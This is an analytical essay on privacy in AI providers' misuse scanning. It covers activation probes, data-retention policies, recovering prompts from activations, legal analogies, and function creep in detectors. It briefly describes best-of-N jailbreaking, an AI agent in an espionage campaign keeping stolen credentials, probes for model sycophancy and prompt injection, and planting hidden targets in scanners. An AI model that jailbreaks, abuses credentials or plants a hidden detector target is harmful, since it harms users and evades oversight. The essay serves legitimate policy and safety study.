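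Sealed hardware does have an advantage over a phone whose software nobody can inspect. If the operator publishes the software, outsiders can look for a reporting probe before they trust the service. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali argues that confidential computing can support strong safety checks without making human access routine. Tetali also lists unsolved difficulties, including software updates and appeals. Appeals are difficult because a user who contests a flag may have to reveal the conversation that the hardware was protecting.

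An assistant inside an encrypted messenger raises these problems and also exposes the messages of people who didn't choose to use it. Suppose one of five friends in an encrypted group chat asks a cloud-based assistant to summarise the last 200 messages. The phone sends the messages to the assistant's server in readable form, the model computes activations for all of them, and a probe scores those activations. The other four friends wrote under a promise of end-to-end encryption and never agreed to this. Green raises a similar case, asking whether WhatsApp's description of a group chat would still be accurate if one member turned on a service that uploads everyone's messages.

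For the four friends, the scan has feature (b), as client-side scanning does. Knodel and colleagues would rule it out because the score would reveal something about the messages to a third party, and because the provider would be using the messages for something other than the summary. A question that one friend types directly to the assistant is different, because the assistant is its intended recipient, as with any other chatbot.

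Green doubts that where data is processed will protect anyone for long, because once a capable assistant has access to everything on a phone, privacy depends on "who is given access to talk to it", wherever it runs. An assistant that can summarise a person's messages can also answer someone else's questions about those messages.

### Zero data retention

A zero-data-retention contract limits what the provider may store, but the provider still has to process the text. A probe needs no stored record, so activation scanning is compatible with the contract, and the analogy with client-side scanning remains inexact.

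Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that zero retention affects only the storage and review of data, and that real-time safety classifiers still apply to all traffic. For Claude Fable 5.1, these classifiers include the cyberattack probe described in its system card, so if a bank uses that model under zero retention, the probe still scans activations from its employees' conversations.

Zero retention also has exceptions. OpenAI's developer documentation says that OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material when customers submit them, and keeps suspect images for manual review even under zero retention. This scan has the same broad purpose as Apple's 2021 plan, though it runs on OpenAI's servers and the documentation mentions only a "classifier". According to the documentation, OpenAI can also store encrypted key/value tensors for up to 24 hours, even under a contract that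 bars it from storing the prompt. These tensors are numbers that the model derives from its activations and can reuse when another prompt begins with the same text.

Zero retention may also not cover the results of scanning. By default, OpenAI keeps logs that may include customers' text and data derived from it, such as classifier outputs. Zero retention keeps "customer content" out of those logs, but the documentation does not expressly exclude classifier outputs. A stored score reveals far less to an outsider than a stored conversation. It would still be a disclosure by the standard of Knodel and colleagues, though OpenAI has never promised that zero retention meets that standard.

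### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In June 2026 Anthropic made zero retention unavailable for its most capable models, the Mythos class, saying that scanning one exchange at a time misses some kinds of misuse. The dispute that followed was about stored prompts and outputs, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said whether the systems that search them use probes. The dispute is still relevant to activation scanning because it shows what a provider may want to keep when a detector that stores nothing proves insufficient.

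Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two kinds of example. The first is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The second is a long campaign of espionage or data extortion, whose separate steps may look like routine work. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent, part of an operation against roughly 50 organisations, delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

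Among these examples, campaigns are the main reason to store text, because a campaign made up of innocent-looking steps may produce no flags to count. A provider could notice a barrage of 300 similar requests by counting flags for each account, without storing any text. The operation in the threat report illustrates the danger, but it is not evidence that 30 days of storage led to its discovery. Anthropic added another reason in September, saying that criminals had stolen business customers' credentials and that this was hard to detect without monitoring traffic over time.

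Under the rule, Anthropic's staff could not read stored conversations by default. Anthropic allowed a small group of approved reviewers to open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and recorded each access in a log that the reviewers could not alter. If customers used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, their data was stored in that cloud. Flagged material could be kept for more than 30 days, and for up to two years according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

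Many customers refused to accept the data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because the questions would have been stored. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that the requirement would be unpopular and could cost it business if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

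OpenAI instead reaffirmed zero retention in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. It agreed with Anthropic about the problem, writing that harmful intentions often become clear only across several interactions. The system would leave the text with the customer, search it there automatically, and send OpenAI only a limited signal.

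On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. Eligible businesses could use Fable with zero retention until the new system was ready, and a public beta followed in November. Under the new system Anthropic retains nothing, but a copy still exists in the customer's cloud account. Some coverage nevertheless treated the system as the end of the retention rule. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) had pointed out in August, when the plan leaked, that where a compulsory copy is stored is a separate question from whether one exists.

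### Who holds the data and who can read it

The arrangements differ in where the text is stored and in what the provider's employees can learn:

| Arrangement | Where the text is stored | What the provider's staff can see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or a cloud company | Flagged conversations, through approved reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account | No conversations; the flags go to the customer |
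| Private Safety Processing, customer storage | On infrastructure the customer controls | The category and severity of an alert |
| Private Safety Processing, OpenAI storage | With OpenAI, in encrypted form | The category and severity of an alert, and the text if the law requires human review |

In every row, software reads the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* makes this its main criticism of both companies, since a promise that employees cannot see the data does not mean that the company's systems cannot. The software has to decrypt a conversation to search it, whoever owns the storage. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, argued in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains something over time.

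Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a flag produces what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. According to Pogorelec, it contains neither prompts nor responses. The cloud company's staff cannot review the stored text, and Anthropic does not use it to train models or classifiers. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards. These protections depend on the customer's choices, because customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, and a business has to turn on each one it wants.

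OpenAI's version has more qualifications than its August announcement suggested. In August, OpenAI wrote that customers would control the keys to any text it stored and that its staff would have no copy. Its later documentation excludes this text from human review "unless required by applicable law", which implies that someone can decrypt it when necessary. OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention from particular customers, after written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its employees may then read what the classifiers flag. For one service, OpenAI may keep a sample of requests for automated review as well as the flagged ones, so storage there does not depend on suspicion either.

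Both companies are trying to get data off their own servers, and this has brought them closer to the design that Apple's critics attacked. The text sits in storage that the customer controls, and the provider's software searches it and sends out a report. Private Safety Processing with customer storage is the nearest match, because OpenAI receives a signal about text that it has promised not to keep. It fails Muffett's test if the customer is the first party. The match is imperfect because OpenAI's servers have already processed the text in readable form to answer the request, and because a cloud account is not a personal device.

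Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the report goes to the customer, so it need not leave the company's control. But to the employee who wrote the prompt, the employer is an outsider. Large businesses negotiated these terms, and their employees are subject to them. People who use chatbots for personal use have even less protection. Anthropic already stored conversations on its consumer plans before June, and OpenAI offers zero retention only to eligible customers who connect to its models through their own software.

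## Whether reading activations is reading the conversation

A provider could defend activation scanning by pointing out that a probe never processes the text itself, only computes a score from a weighted sum of activations. Whether this is more private than reading the conversation depends on how much of the conversation the activations contain, whether they also contain information the user never wrote, and how much of either the score retains.

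### Recovering the text from activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for the standard design of language model, two different prompts produce different activations at their last token with probability one. Researchers had often assumed that a model loses the exact wording of a prompt as it processes it, because several steps of the computation can turn different inputs into the same output.

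The proof relies on the fact that the distance between two prompts' activations varies smoothly with the model's parameters. A function this smooth is zero either for every setting of the parameters or only on a vanishingly thin set, like a line on a sheet of paper. The first case is ruled out because, for any two different prompts, one can construct a setting that gives them different activations. Training starts from random parameters, which have no chance of falling in the thin set, and ordinary training steps do not move them into it. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike in any of the six models they tested.

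Every prompt has its own activations, and Nikolaou and colleagues devised a method for recovering the prompt from them. The activation for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so an attacker can try candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first activation, then keep it and move on to the second. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million trials (20 × 50,257). Testing every possible prompt of that length would take about 10⁹⁴ trials. The method also chooses which candidates to try first, and it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, in an average of 28 seconds each. It did equally well on 10-token prompts to compressed versions of two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

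Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on GPT-2's last layer. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with a longer run and more candidates. Most of the errors were in common function words, and the search recovered content words almost perfectly, so in a question about someone's diagnosis it would be more likely to get an "of" wrong than the name of the disease.

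Much longer texts can also be recovered. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025), Dong, Meng and colleagues rebuilt a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle-layer activations of a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters. The reconstruction scored 86.88 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of original tokens recovered with the share of reconstructed tokens that were correct. Many mistakes were close to the original text. In one message about a family conflict, the attack turned "ex-boyfriend" into "ex-boy boyfriend", but the story remained easy to follow.

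These attacks require the activations for every token at some layer, and usually the model's weights as well. Nikolaou and colleagues note that the last activation alone determines the prompt in principle, but they have no efficient way to recover the prompt from it. Dong and colleagues managed without the weights by training a second model to translate activations back into text. On a Llama-3 model with 70 billion parameters, this scored about 91 for mental health questions but only about 60 for programming questions, which were less like the translator's training data. Disguising the activations may not help much. *Hidden No More* describes reconstructing prompts almost perfectly from internal data that a service had shuffled to hide the prompts from the outside computers doing its processing. Dong and colleagues tried four defences, including random noise, and none stopped their attack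 without badly damaging the model's usefulness.

A chatbot provider could carry out this attack but would gain nothing from it, because it already has the text. Recovery matters when activations are shared more widely than the text or kept longer. Dong and colleagues consider, among other attackers, an outside safety auditor who receives activations to check and secretly keeps a copy. A provider that hired such an auditor would in effect be handing over its users' conversations. Stored activations raise the same issue. Google's researchers saved the activations of their training examples to disk, including those from sampled user traffic, and someone with that file and the model's weights could probably rebuild much of what the users had typed. Nikolaou and colleagues also name a leaked cache of key/value tensors as a natural target for their method. OpenAI may store such tensors briefly,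 in encrypted form, even under zero data retention.

Nikolaou and colleagues call activations "the prompt in disguise" and conclude that any system storing them should have the same data protection duties as one storing the text. This reasoning is sound for anyone who has the model's weights. Being stored as numbers does not make activations anonymous, any more than it makes a text file anonymous.

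### What the activations add to the text

Strictly speaking, activations cannot contain more information about a user than the text does, because the model computes them from the text by a fixed procedure. Anyone with the text and the model can recompute them. But some facts are easier to extract from activations, because they combine what the user wrote with some of what the model learned about the world in training. Similarly, a patient and a radiologist can look at the same chest X-ray, but only the radiologist has the knowledge to recognize pneumonia.

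The activations for a small town's name contain its rough position, even when the user typed only the name. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which probes predicted a place's location from the activations for its name. Names in the same country tend to resemble each other, so a program given only the letters could explain 61% of the variation in location. Probes on a Llama-2 model with 70 billion parameters explained 91%. For addresses and landmarks within New York City, the probe had little advantage, explaining 36% of the variation compared with 33% for the letters alone.

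Facts about the user are more sensitive. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of User Are You?*, searched the activations of several open-weight chatbots for signs of the user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status. Real conversations with reliable labels are scarce, so they had ChatGPT and Llama play users with given characteristics. Linear probes could then identify those characteristics from the chatbot's activations. The probes also predicted the self-reported gender of real Reddit commenters with 89.5% accuracy. The researchers initially included non-binary users but dropped the category, partly because the artificial conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

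Chen and colleagues then altered the activations along the direction a probe had found for a user characteristic, without changing the user's words. The replies changed much as they did when the user stated the characteristic. As the researchers raised the model's internal estimate of a user's wealth, the chatbot suggested more expensive products. The estimate therefore helps produce the model's answer, which word statistics alone would not show.

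The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look. An earlier paper from the same group, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), contains the detailed results for one Llama-2 chatbot. Garg compared them with a simple classifier that used no language model and only counted short sequences of words and letters in the same artificial conversations:

| Characteristic | Always guessing the commonest group | Word and letter counts | Probes on activations |
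|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 96–98% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 91–94% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 93–96% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 95–97% |

Garg measures what a probe adds by the share of the remaining gap that it closes:

share = (probe − word counts) / (perfect score − word counts)

For gender, the better of the two probes closes about a quarter of the gap, (94 − 92) / (100 − 92). For education, the share is negative because the counts did better than the probe. A language model playing a teenager evidently writes so obviously like one that the activations could add little.

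Real conversations reveal much less. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) tested probes on two collections of conversations with real people. The probes beat simple guessing only in some of the later layers, and for one attribute, education, they did not beat it at all. Kimi K2.6, a large model that read the conversations as text, did better than always guessing the most common group only for gender and English proficiency.

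The danger that a provider will infer a user's income or education comes mostly from the conversation, because a provider with the text could look for those things without a probe. Using activations reduces the computation needed, because the chatbot has already done most of it. Neither of the January papers from Anthropic and Google mentions a probe for users' characteristics.

### How much the original activations matter

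Activations might also reveal something about the model's own behaviour that nobody could learn from the transcript. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested how much worse a detector performs without the activations from the run in which the behaviour occurred.

In the main experiment, a model read a person's account of a quarrel and judged whether that person had been in the wrong. The prompt also hinted at the answer the user preferred. Each detector was used to identify whether the hint had changed the model's answer, a sign of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). One detector used the model's original computations. Three others each used a second run of the same model on a changed version of the exchange: a paraphrase, the same words packed into a single message, or the same conversation with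 an added instruction saying it was a replay. In another experiment, the model reviewed a proposed code change that came with a hidden instruction to accept it, an attack called prompt injection.

The results are in AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Detectors using the original activations scored highest in every setting, but they beat the strongest alternative by at most 0.014, or 14 more correct choices in 1,000 pairs of positive and negative cases. In the sycophancy test, detectors for Qwen3-14B scored 0.96 with the original activations, 0.95 with the repackaged words and 0.88 with the paraphrase.

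The advantage was often larger on questions where paraphrasing alone changed the answer the model gave without the hint. The detectors in this comparison all worked from the original wording, and all did worse on these questions than on the rest. Oldfield and colleagues did not investigate why the original activations help.

These experiments provide little direct evidence about catching people who misuse a chatbot. They concerned sycophancy and prompt injection, where the question is why the model acted as it did. A request for a nerve agent, by contrast, is usually visible in the text. The detectors were also small trained additions to the model, more elaborate than a linear probe. Since all the alternatives used activations from the same model, the experiments do not show that a text classifier would do as well.

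If running the model again on the same text recovers almost all of the activations, a promise to delete them protects a user very little as long as the text and the model are kept. Oldfield and colleagues rebuilt their "original" computations by replaying the exact tokens, and the detectors worked nearly as well on these as on the live ones.

### A scanner that emits one bit

The strongest argument that activation scanning respects privacy is that the scanner outputs only a score. Suppose a scanner processes every conversation in full, keeps no copy, and outputs a single bit, which is 1 if the user asked for help making a nerve agent and 0 otherwise. Knodel and colleagues would count even this as a breach of end-to-end encryption. Ordinary chatbots aren't end-to-end encrypted, so for them it matters how much the bit reveals.

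In information theory, an outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so rare outcomes carry more than common ones. If a scanner flags 0.05% of exchanges, as Anthropic's system did in its trial, the absence of a flag carries about 0.0007 bits and a flag carries about 11. Encoding a 20-token prompt with GPT-2's vocabulary can take 312 bits. By this measure, the scanner discloses almost nothing about nearly all users, and most of a flagged user's conversation stays private.

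But this measure depends only on how surprising a result is, not on how sensitive it is. A scanner that fired equally rarely could report that the user was considering an abortion or had criticised the government, while disclosing the same number of bits. Small disclosures also add up. If 20 probes each give an independent yes or no, with both answers equally likely, their combined results can distinguish about a million people (2²⁰). Probes for rare misconduct would reveal far less, but probes for ordinary characteristics could come close.

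Real systems also produce more than one bit. A probe can compute a score at every token, and a provider that logged all the scores could see where a conversation became suspicious. More importantly, a score can lead to further reading of the conversation, as it did for the 5.5% of exchanges that Anthropic's probe escalated. The one-bit argument fits a probe that only triggers refusals much better than one that selects conversations for someone or something else to read.

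### Drug dogs and thermal imagers

The US Supreme Court considered something close to a one-bit scanner in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005). While one state trooper wrote Roy Caballes a warning for speeding, another walked a drug dog around his car. The dog reacted at the boot, where the police found marijuana. The Court ruled six to two that the police had needed no suspicion of drugs to use the dog. The majority reasoned that nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing contraband, and that a sniff that reveals only contraband leaves everything lawful hidden.

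In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), by contrast, the Court had held by five votes to four that pointing a thermal imager at a home was a search. Federal agents had used one to find that part of Danny Kyllo's home in Oregon was unusually warm. They used this finding to get a warrant and discovered more than 100 marijuana plants growing under lamps. The imager showed only crude patches of heat, but it could have revealed lawful and intimate matters, such as the hour at which someone took a bath. The majority in *Caballes* cited this ability to detect lawful activity to explain why a dog was acceptable and the imager was not.

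A probe resembles the drug dog in that it reports on only one target. Its weights are fixed, and it outputs a score for that target whatever else the activations contain. Other probes could extract a user's age from the same activations, but that does not mean this one does, just as a drug dog does not search for everything it could be trained to find.

The comparison is weaker on the point most important to the Court's argument, which is that the dog looks for a substance that is illegal to possess. A probe for questions about nerve agents detects conversations that only sometimes involve a crime. Asking such a question is usually lawful, and the person asking may be a student, a novelist or someone who has just read the news. In this respect the probe is more like the imager, which detected heat that could have come from lamps or a bath.

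Justice David Souter objected in his dissent that even dogs do not meet the majority's standard. He called the infallible dog a creature of legal fiction and cited a study in which dogs in artificial tests gave false alerts 12.5% to 60% of the time, depending on the length of the search. After a false alert, the police open a boot that contains only private things. Likewise, when a probe wrongly flags an exchange, escalation subjects it to a closer reading.

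*Kyllo* and *Caballes* both concern police conduct under the Fourth Amendment, which does not restrict a company that scans its own service on its own initiative. Location also mattered. Kyllo was in his home, while Caballes was on a public road. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the Court held that bringing a drug dog to a front door was a search. A chatbot conversation takes place on a company's server, but it often covers things that people would otherwise say only at home.

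### Whether it matters that no person looks

In 2005, during the controversy over the US government's warrantless wiretapping, the federal judge Richard Posner defended automated surveillance in *The Washington Post*. He argued that collecting and processing data by machine cannot in itself invade privacy, because "a computer is not a sentient being". He thought automatic sifting even protects people, because it keeps most private data away from intelligence officers. Google used to defend scanning Gmail messages for advertising in a similar way, stressing that no human read them.

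By Posner's argument, a probe that scans activations would leave privacy intact in nearly every conversation. A provider has to look for misuse somehow, and a probe that screens out 94.5% of exchanges keeps them from being examined more closely by a text classifier or a person.

The security expert Bruce Schneier answered this kind of argument in *Surveillance by Algorithm* (2014). He observed that people do not mind undressing in front of a dog because the dog will not remember the details or tell anyone. A computer can store and share what it processes, and its output can affect how others treat a person. Someone watched by a computer therefore has to trust everyone who may later use the record.

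Posner could reply that the harm then lies in people's later use of the information, which the law should regulate. But people may never use it. When a flag from Anthropic's system blocks a reply or sends a request to a different model, the user bears the consequence although nobody has looked. A machine can cause, on its own, both kinds of privacy harm that the legal scholar Ryan Calo distinguishes in *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2011). One is the unwelcome sense of being observed, which can make people censor themselves whether or not anyone is watching. The other is the unexpected or forced use of information about a person against that person.

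A chatbot has to process every word a user writes to reply, and the user has asked it to. Few people would say that this alone violates the user's privacy, so it is hard to argue that all machine reading does. If a probe on the same activations violates privacy, the reason must be what the probe is used for or who learns the result.

In *Privacy in Context* (2010), the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum sets out a theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which people share it. A description of a flow must specify the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it moves. For example, patients tell doctors about their symptoms in confidence, so it violates the norms of medicine for an employer to obtain the same facts, even if they are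 accurate and the employer didn't break in to get them.

A parent who asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to store together sends the question to the provider in return for an answer. If a probe scores the question and the score only determines whether the chatbot replies, the recipient is the same and the terms change slightly. If a high score sends the question to a human reviewer, it reaches a new recipient whom the parent may not have had in mind. If the provider reports the parent to the police, the information moves from a request for advice into a criminal investigation, where quite different norms apply.

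The norms for chatbots are not settled. People use them as search engines, tutors and confidants, and the closest older settings have different norms. Librarians traditionally keep borrowing records private. Therapists also keep secrets, but in many American states they must act when a patient seriously threatens someone. Nissenbaum's theory favours established norms by default, but a new practice can be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better. A probe with a narrow target might pass this test if it prevents serious harm and its results are shared only as far as necessary. The theory gives much less support to the same probe if its scores reach advertisers or employers.

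### Whether a score is personal data

European data protection law applies whether or not a person looks at the data, which supports Posner's critics. Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and it defines processing to include almost any operation on such data, automated or not. Computing a score from an identifiable user's prompt is therefore processing, even if the provider discards the result immediately. If the provider stores the score, the score itself may also be personal data.

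The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the most useful guidance in *Nowak* (2017), which concerned a trainee accountant who wanted to see his script from an exam he had failed. The Court held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person, and that this covers opinions and assessments as well as facts. The examiner's comments were therefore the candidate's personal data. Like those comments, a probe's score assesses what someone wrote, and it is used to decide how to treat that person. It is very likely personal data as long as the provider can connect it to an account holder. The Court was interpreting an earlier directive, but the GDPR keeps essentially the same definition.

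*YS and Others* (2014) is weak support for a provider that might argue a score is not the user's personal data. The Court held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself the applicant's personal data, although the facts about the applicant were. That analysis was about how the law applied to a situation, whereas a score evaluates the user's own words.

Some scores would receive stronger protection. Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the processing of data that reveal sensitive facts such as health, political opinions or sexual orientation. In *OT* (2022), a Lithuanian case, the Court held that this includes data from which someone can infer the sensitive fact, such as the name of an official's partner. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. A stored score from a probe for suicidal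 thoughts would therefore probably count as health data, even if the user was only writing a story. A score from a probe for nerve agents fits Article 9 less easily. Article 10 restricts data about criminal offences, but it is less clear that an unverified score would count as such data.

Scanning can still be lawful under this label, but the provider needs a legal basis, must limit how long it keeps the score, and must respect certain user rights to be told about the score and to contest it. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about credit scores, the Court also held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

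Removing the user's name helps only in part. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), a European banking authority had sent people's comments to a consultancy with codes in place of names. The Court held that such data can remain personal for the sender, who has the key to the codes, but may not be personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. By that reasoning, if a provider gave an outside auditor coded scores that the auditor could not trace to anybody, the scores might not be personal data in the auditor's hands.

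Coded activations would be riskier to share, because an auditor who also had the model's weights could recover prompts by the methods of Nikolaou and colleagues or Dong and colleagues, and people put their names, addresses and employers into prompts. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a language model's parameters are not personal data, because training turns its source texts into abstract mathematical representations. As Nikolaou and colleagues point out, that argument concerned training texts. It does not cover the activations computed from a user's prompt, which still contain the prompt.

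## Function creep

Hundreds of publications a year complain of function creep, but the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops found no paper on the concept itself. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), he defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". In other words, small adjustments turn a system into something else before anyone has had a proper chance to object. Koops adds that anyone who uses the term is arguing that an apparently minor extension is a change in kind and needs debate.

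The debate about scanners is over whether each new target has its own justification. Three questions help to tell function creep from an extension made openly. Did the company announce the target before scanning for it? Did it give reasons for that particular target? Could the people affected refuse?

Refusal is the hardest of these to define. Since a misuse scan cannot let individuals opt out, refusal has to mean something weaker, such as moving to a model or service without the scan, or objecting loudly enough that the company drops it. Apple's photo scan passes this test, because Apple announced it, argued for it and dropped it after the public objected. A target can therefore pass the test and still be a bad idea, and nobody can apply the test to a target they don't know about.

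### How easily a provider can add a target

An essay from the AI Now Institute argues that function creep is the normal way algorithmic systems operate, partly because they are easy to alter. Probes are easy to alter too, since a provider needs only new labelled examples and a new set of weights to scan for a new subject. The chatbot itself doesn't change, the extra computing is negligible, and users see no difference unless the provider acts on the scores.

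*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) reduces even this work. It trains a small neural network to recognise 23 "cognitive elements" in a model's activations, such as making a threat, building trust and discussing taxation. The network learns each element from about 300 short examples written by GPT-4.1. An operator then combines the elements into rules with AND, OR and NOT. Adding an element requires new examples and further training, but writing a new rule with existing elements requires neither.

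Rozenfeld and colleagues wrote nine rules and tested them on conversations that GPT-4.1 had also written. These are the results from one of their experiments:

| Rule | Elements that must appear in the conversation | Misuse caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Creating content, plus personal information or a request to click or to provide something | 97% | 0% |
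| SQL injection (an attack on databases) | Writing a database query, plus incorrect syntax | 94% | 0% |
| Delusional thinking | Conspiracy talk, plus flattery, emotional closeness or posing as human | 92% | 0% |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | Creating content, LGBTQ+ topics, plus threats or hate speech | 99% | 0% |
| Racism | Creating content, ethnic or racial identity, plus threats or hate speech | 100% | 9% |
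| Elections | Creating content, plus electoral politics | 99% | 1% |
| Tax authority scam | Threats, plus taxation | 94% | 0% |
| Romance scam | Emotional closeness, building trust or posing as human, plus payment tools or an instruction to the user | 96% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | Personal information, payment tools, plus an instruction to the user | 89% | 14% |

In the main comparison with other detectors, the average AUROC was 0.99, and no rule, including those for racism and online shopping, flagged more than 2% of harmless conversations. Rozenfeld and colleagues do not explain the difference. On more general material, the system flagged 0.8% of one public set of dialogues and 8.8% of another. A rate of 8.8% is far too high for a service with millions of users.

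Rozenfeld and colleagues intended the elections rule to catch propaganda, but it contains nothing about deception or manipulation. They define "creating content" as producing posts, articles or reports, and "electoral politics" as the presence of elections, parties, candidates or partisan views. A student's essay on a party manifesto meets both conditions, as does a candidate's leaflet. The low error rate in the table depends on which harmless conversations the researchers included.

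The rules on racism and anti-LGBTQ content apply only when threats or hate speech are present. But an operator could delete that condition in seconds, and the rules would then flag anyone who used the chatbot to write about gay life or an ethnic minority. The 23 elements allow 253 pairs (23 × 22 / 2) and 1,771 combinations of three, and an operator could target any of these without further training.

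Rozenfeld and colleagues also built a tool that writes the elements, rules and training examples from a plain description of what the operator wants to detect. Without manual work, the resulting rules caught 97% of a set of examples labelled "political risk" from an existing benchmark. Elements defined with English examples also worked in Spanish and Mandarin in the four categories tested. Because the examples are plain text, another company can use them to set up the same detector on its own model.

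GAVEL is a research system, and Rozenfeld and colleagues report no use of it on live traffic. If an operator publishes its GAVEL rules, anyone can see when a condition has been removed, whereas readers can't interpret a change in the thousands of numerical weights of an ordinary probe. So although GAVEL's design makes new targets easy to add, it could also make them easier to notice.

### A hidden second purpose

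Research on client-side scanning provides a precedent for adding an undisclosed target to a scanner. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who supplies the image-matching algorithm for a scanner on people's phones, perhaps under a government mandate. They trained ten models to recognise copies of known images, as NeuralHash does, and trained each model to recognise a different chosen person's face as well.

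The models typically recognised about 67% of new photos of that person, compared with about 1% for models trained only to match copies. Learning to recognise the person did not make these models noticeably worse at their official purpose of detecting copies. They scored 59.2 on a 100-point measure of copy detection, compared with 59.4 for the ordinary models.

To activate the face search, the attacker also needs an entry in the database of illegal images that matches the face. Jain and colleagues showed that one entry is often enough. Using photos of dogs in place of illegal images, they altered an image very slightly so that its fingerprint matched the average fingerprint of the target's face. To an auditor, the altered picture would look like another illegal image. The false alarm rate would not reveal the hidden purpose either, because it is about 2,800 per million images with or without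 it. The models did not recognise other people's faces, so an auditor would have to know whom to test for and have photos of that person.

The training method should carry over to probes to some extent, because a probe also learns from labelled examples. Someone who slipped conversations about a trade union into the examples of cyberattacks could produce a probe that responds to both. A linear probe has only one list of weights, so it may struggle to learn two unrelated subjects without making more mistakes on the first. Google's probe design includes a small neural network, which gives it more capacity. Jain and colleagues did not test probes, so it is unknown how well this would work. The risk would be greatest if companies began sharing training examples, as Rozenfeld and colleagues hope, because a company could then unknowingly train its own probe to detect a hidden target.

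An ordinary chatbot provider would usually have no need to hide a second purpose inside a probe. The attacker in Jain and colleagues' paper cannot otherwise see the photos and has to get the algorithm past an auditor. The provider can already read the conversations and runs its probes on its own servers, so it could search for a secret target by running another probe. Outsiders were able to reverse-engineer NeuralHash because Apple had put it on their phones, but they have no copy of a provider's probes. A hidden second purpose would be useful mainly where outsiders can inspect the software, as with confidential computing, or where someone other than the provider supplies the probe.

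A probe's secret target is also easier to discover when the probe has visible effects. If a probe blocks replies about a trade union, users will eventually compare their experiences, but they have nothing to compare if it only records scores.

### The targets announced so far

Google has named one target for its probes, cyberattacks. Anthropic has described more of its safeguards, though it does not always specify which kind of detector it uses:

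| Date | Target that Anthropic described | Does Anthropic say that a probe looks for it? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes |
| February 2026 | Cyber misuse | Yes |
| April 2026 | Three grades of cyber activity, including work that is usually legitimate | Yes |
| June 2026 | Advanced biology research, copying Claude's abilities into another model, and building frontier AI models | No |

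Anthropic's text classifiers already covered the weapons target before January, and only the method was new. Anthropic had a strong argument for the target because such weapons can kill many people. Notice of the new method was the weak point, since the paper describing the production system appeared after a month's trial on users' traffic. Still, a user who had accepted the older classifiers would have little reason to object to the purpose.

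Anthropic has extended its activation probes to cyber misuse. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced the new probes on 5 February, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. They did not say how many there were, but Cyber Security News reported six. They argued that attackers could use the same ability that had let Opus 4.6 find more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. They also warned that Anthropic might start blocking traffic in real time, and that this would create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work.

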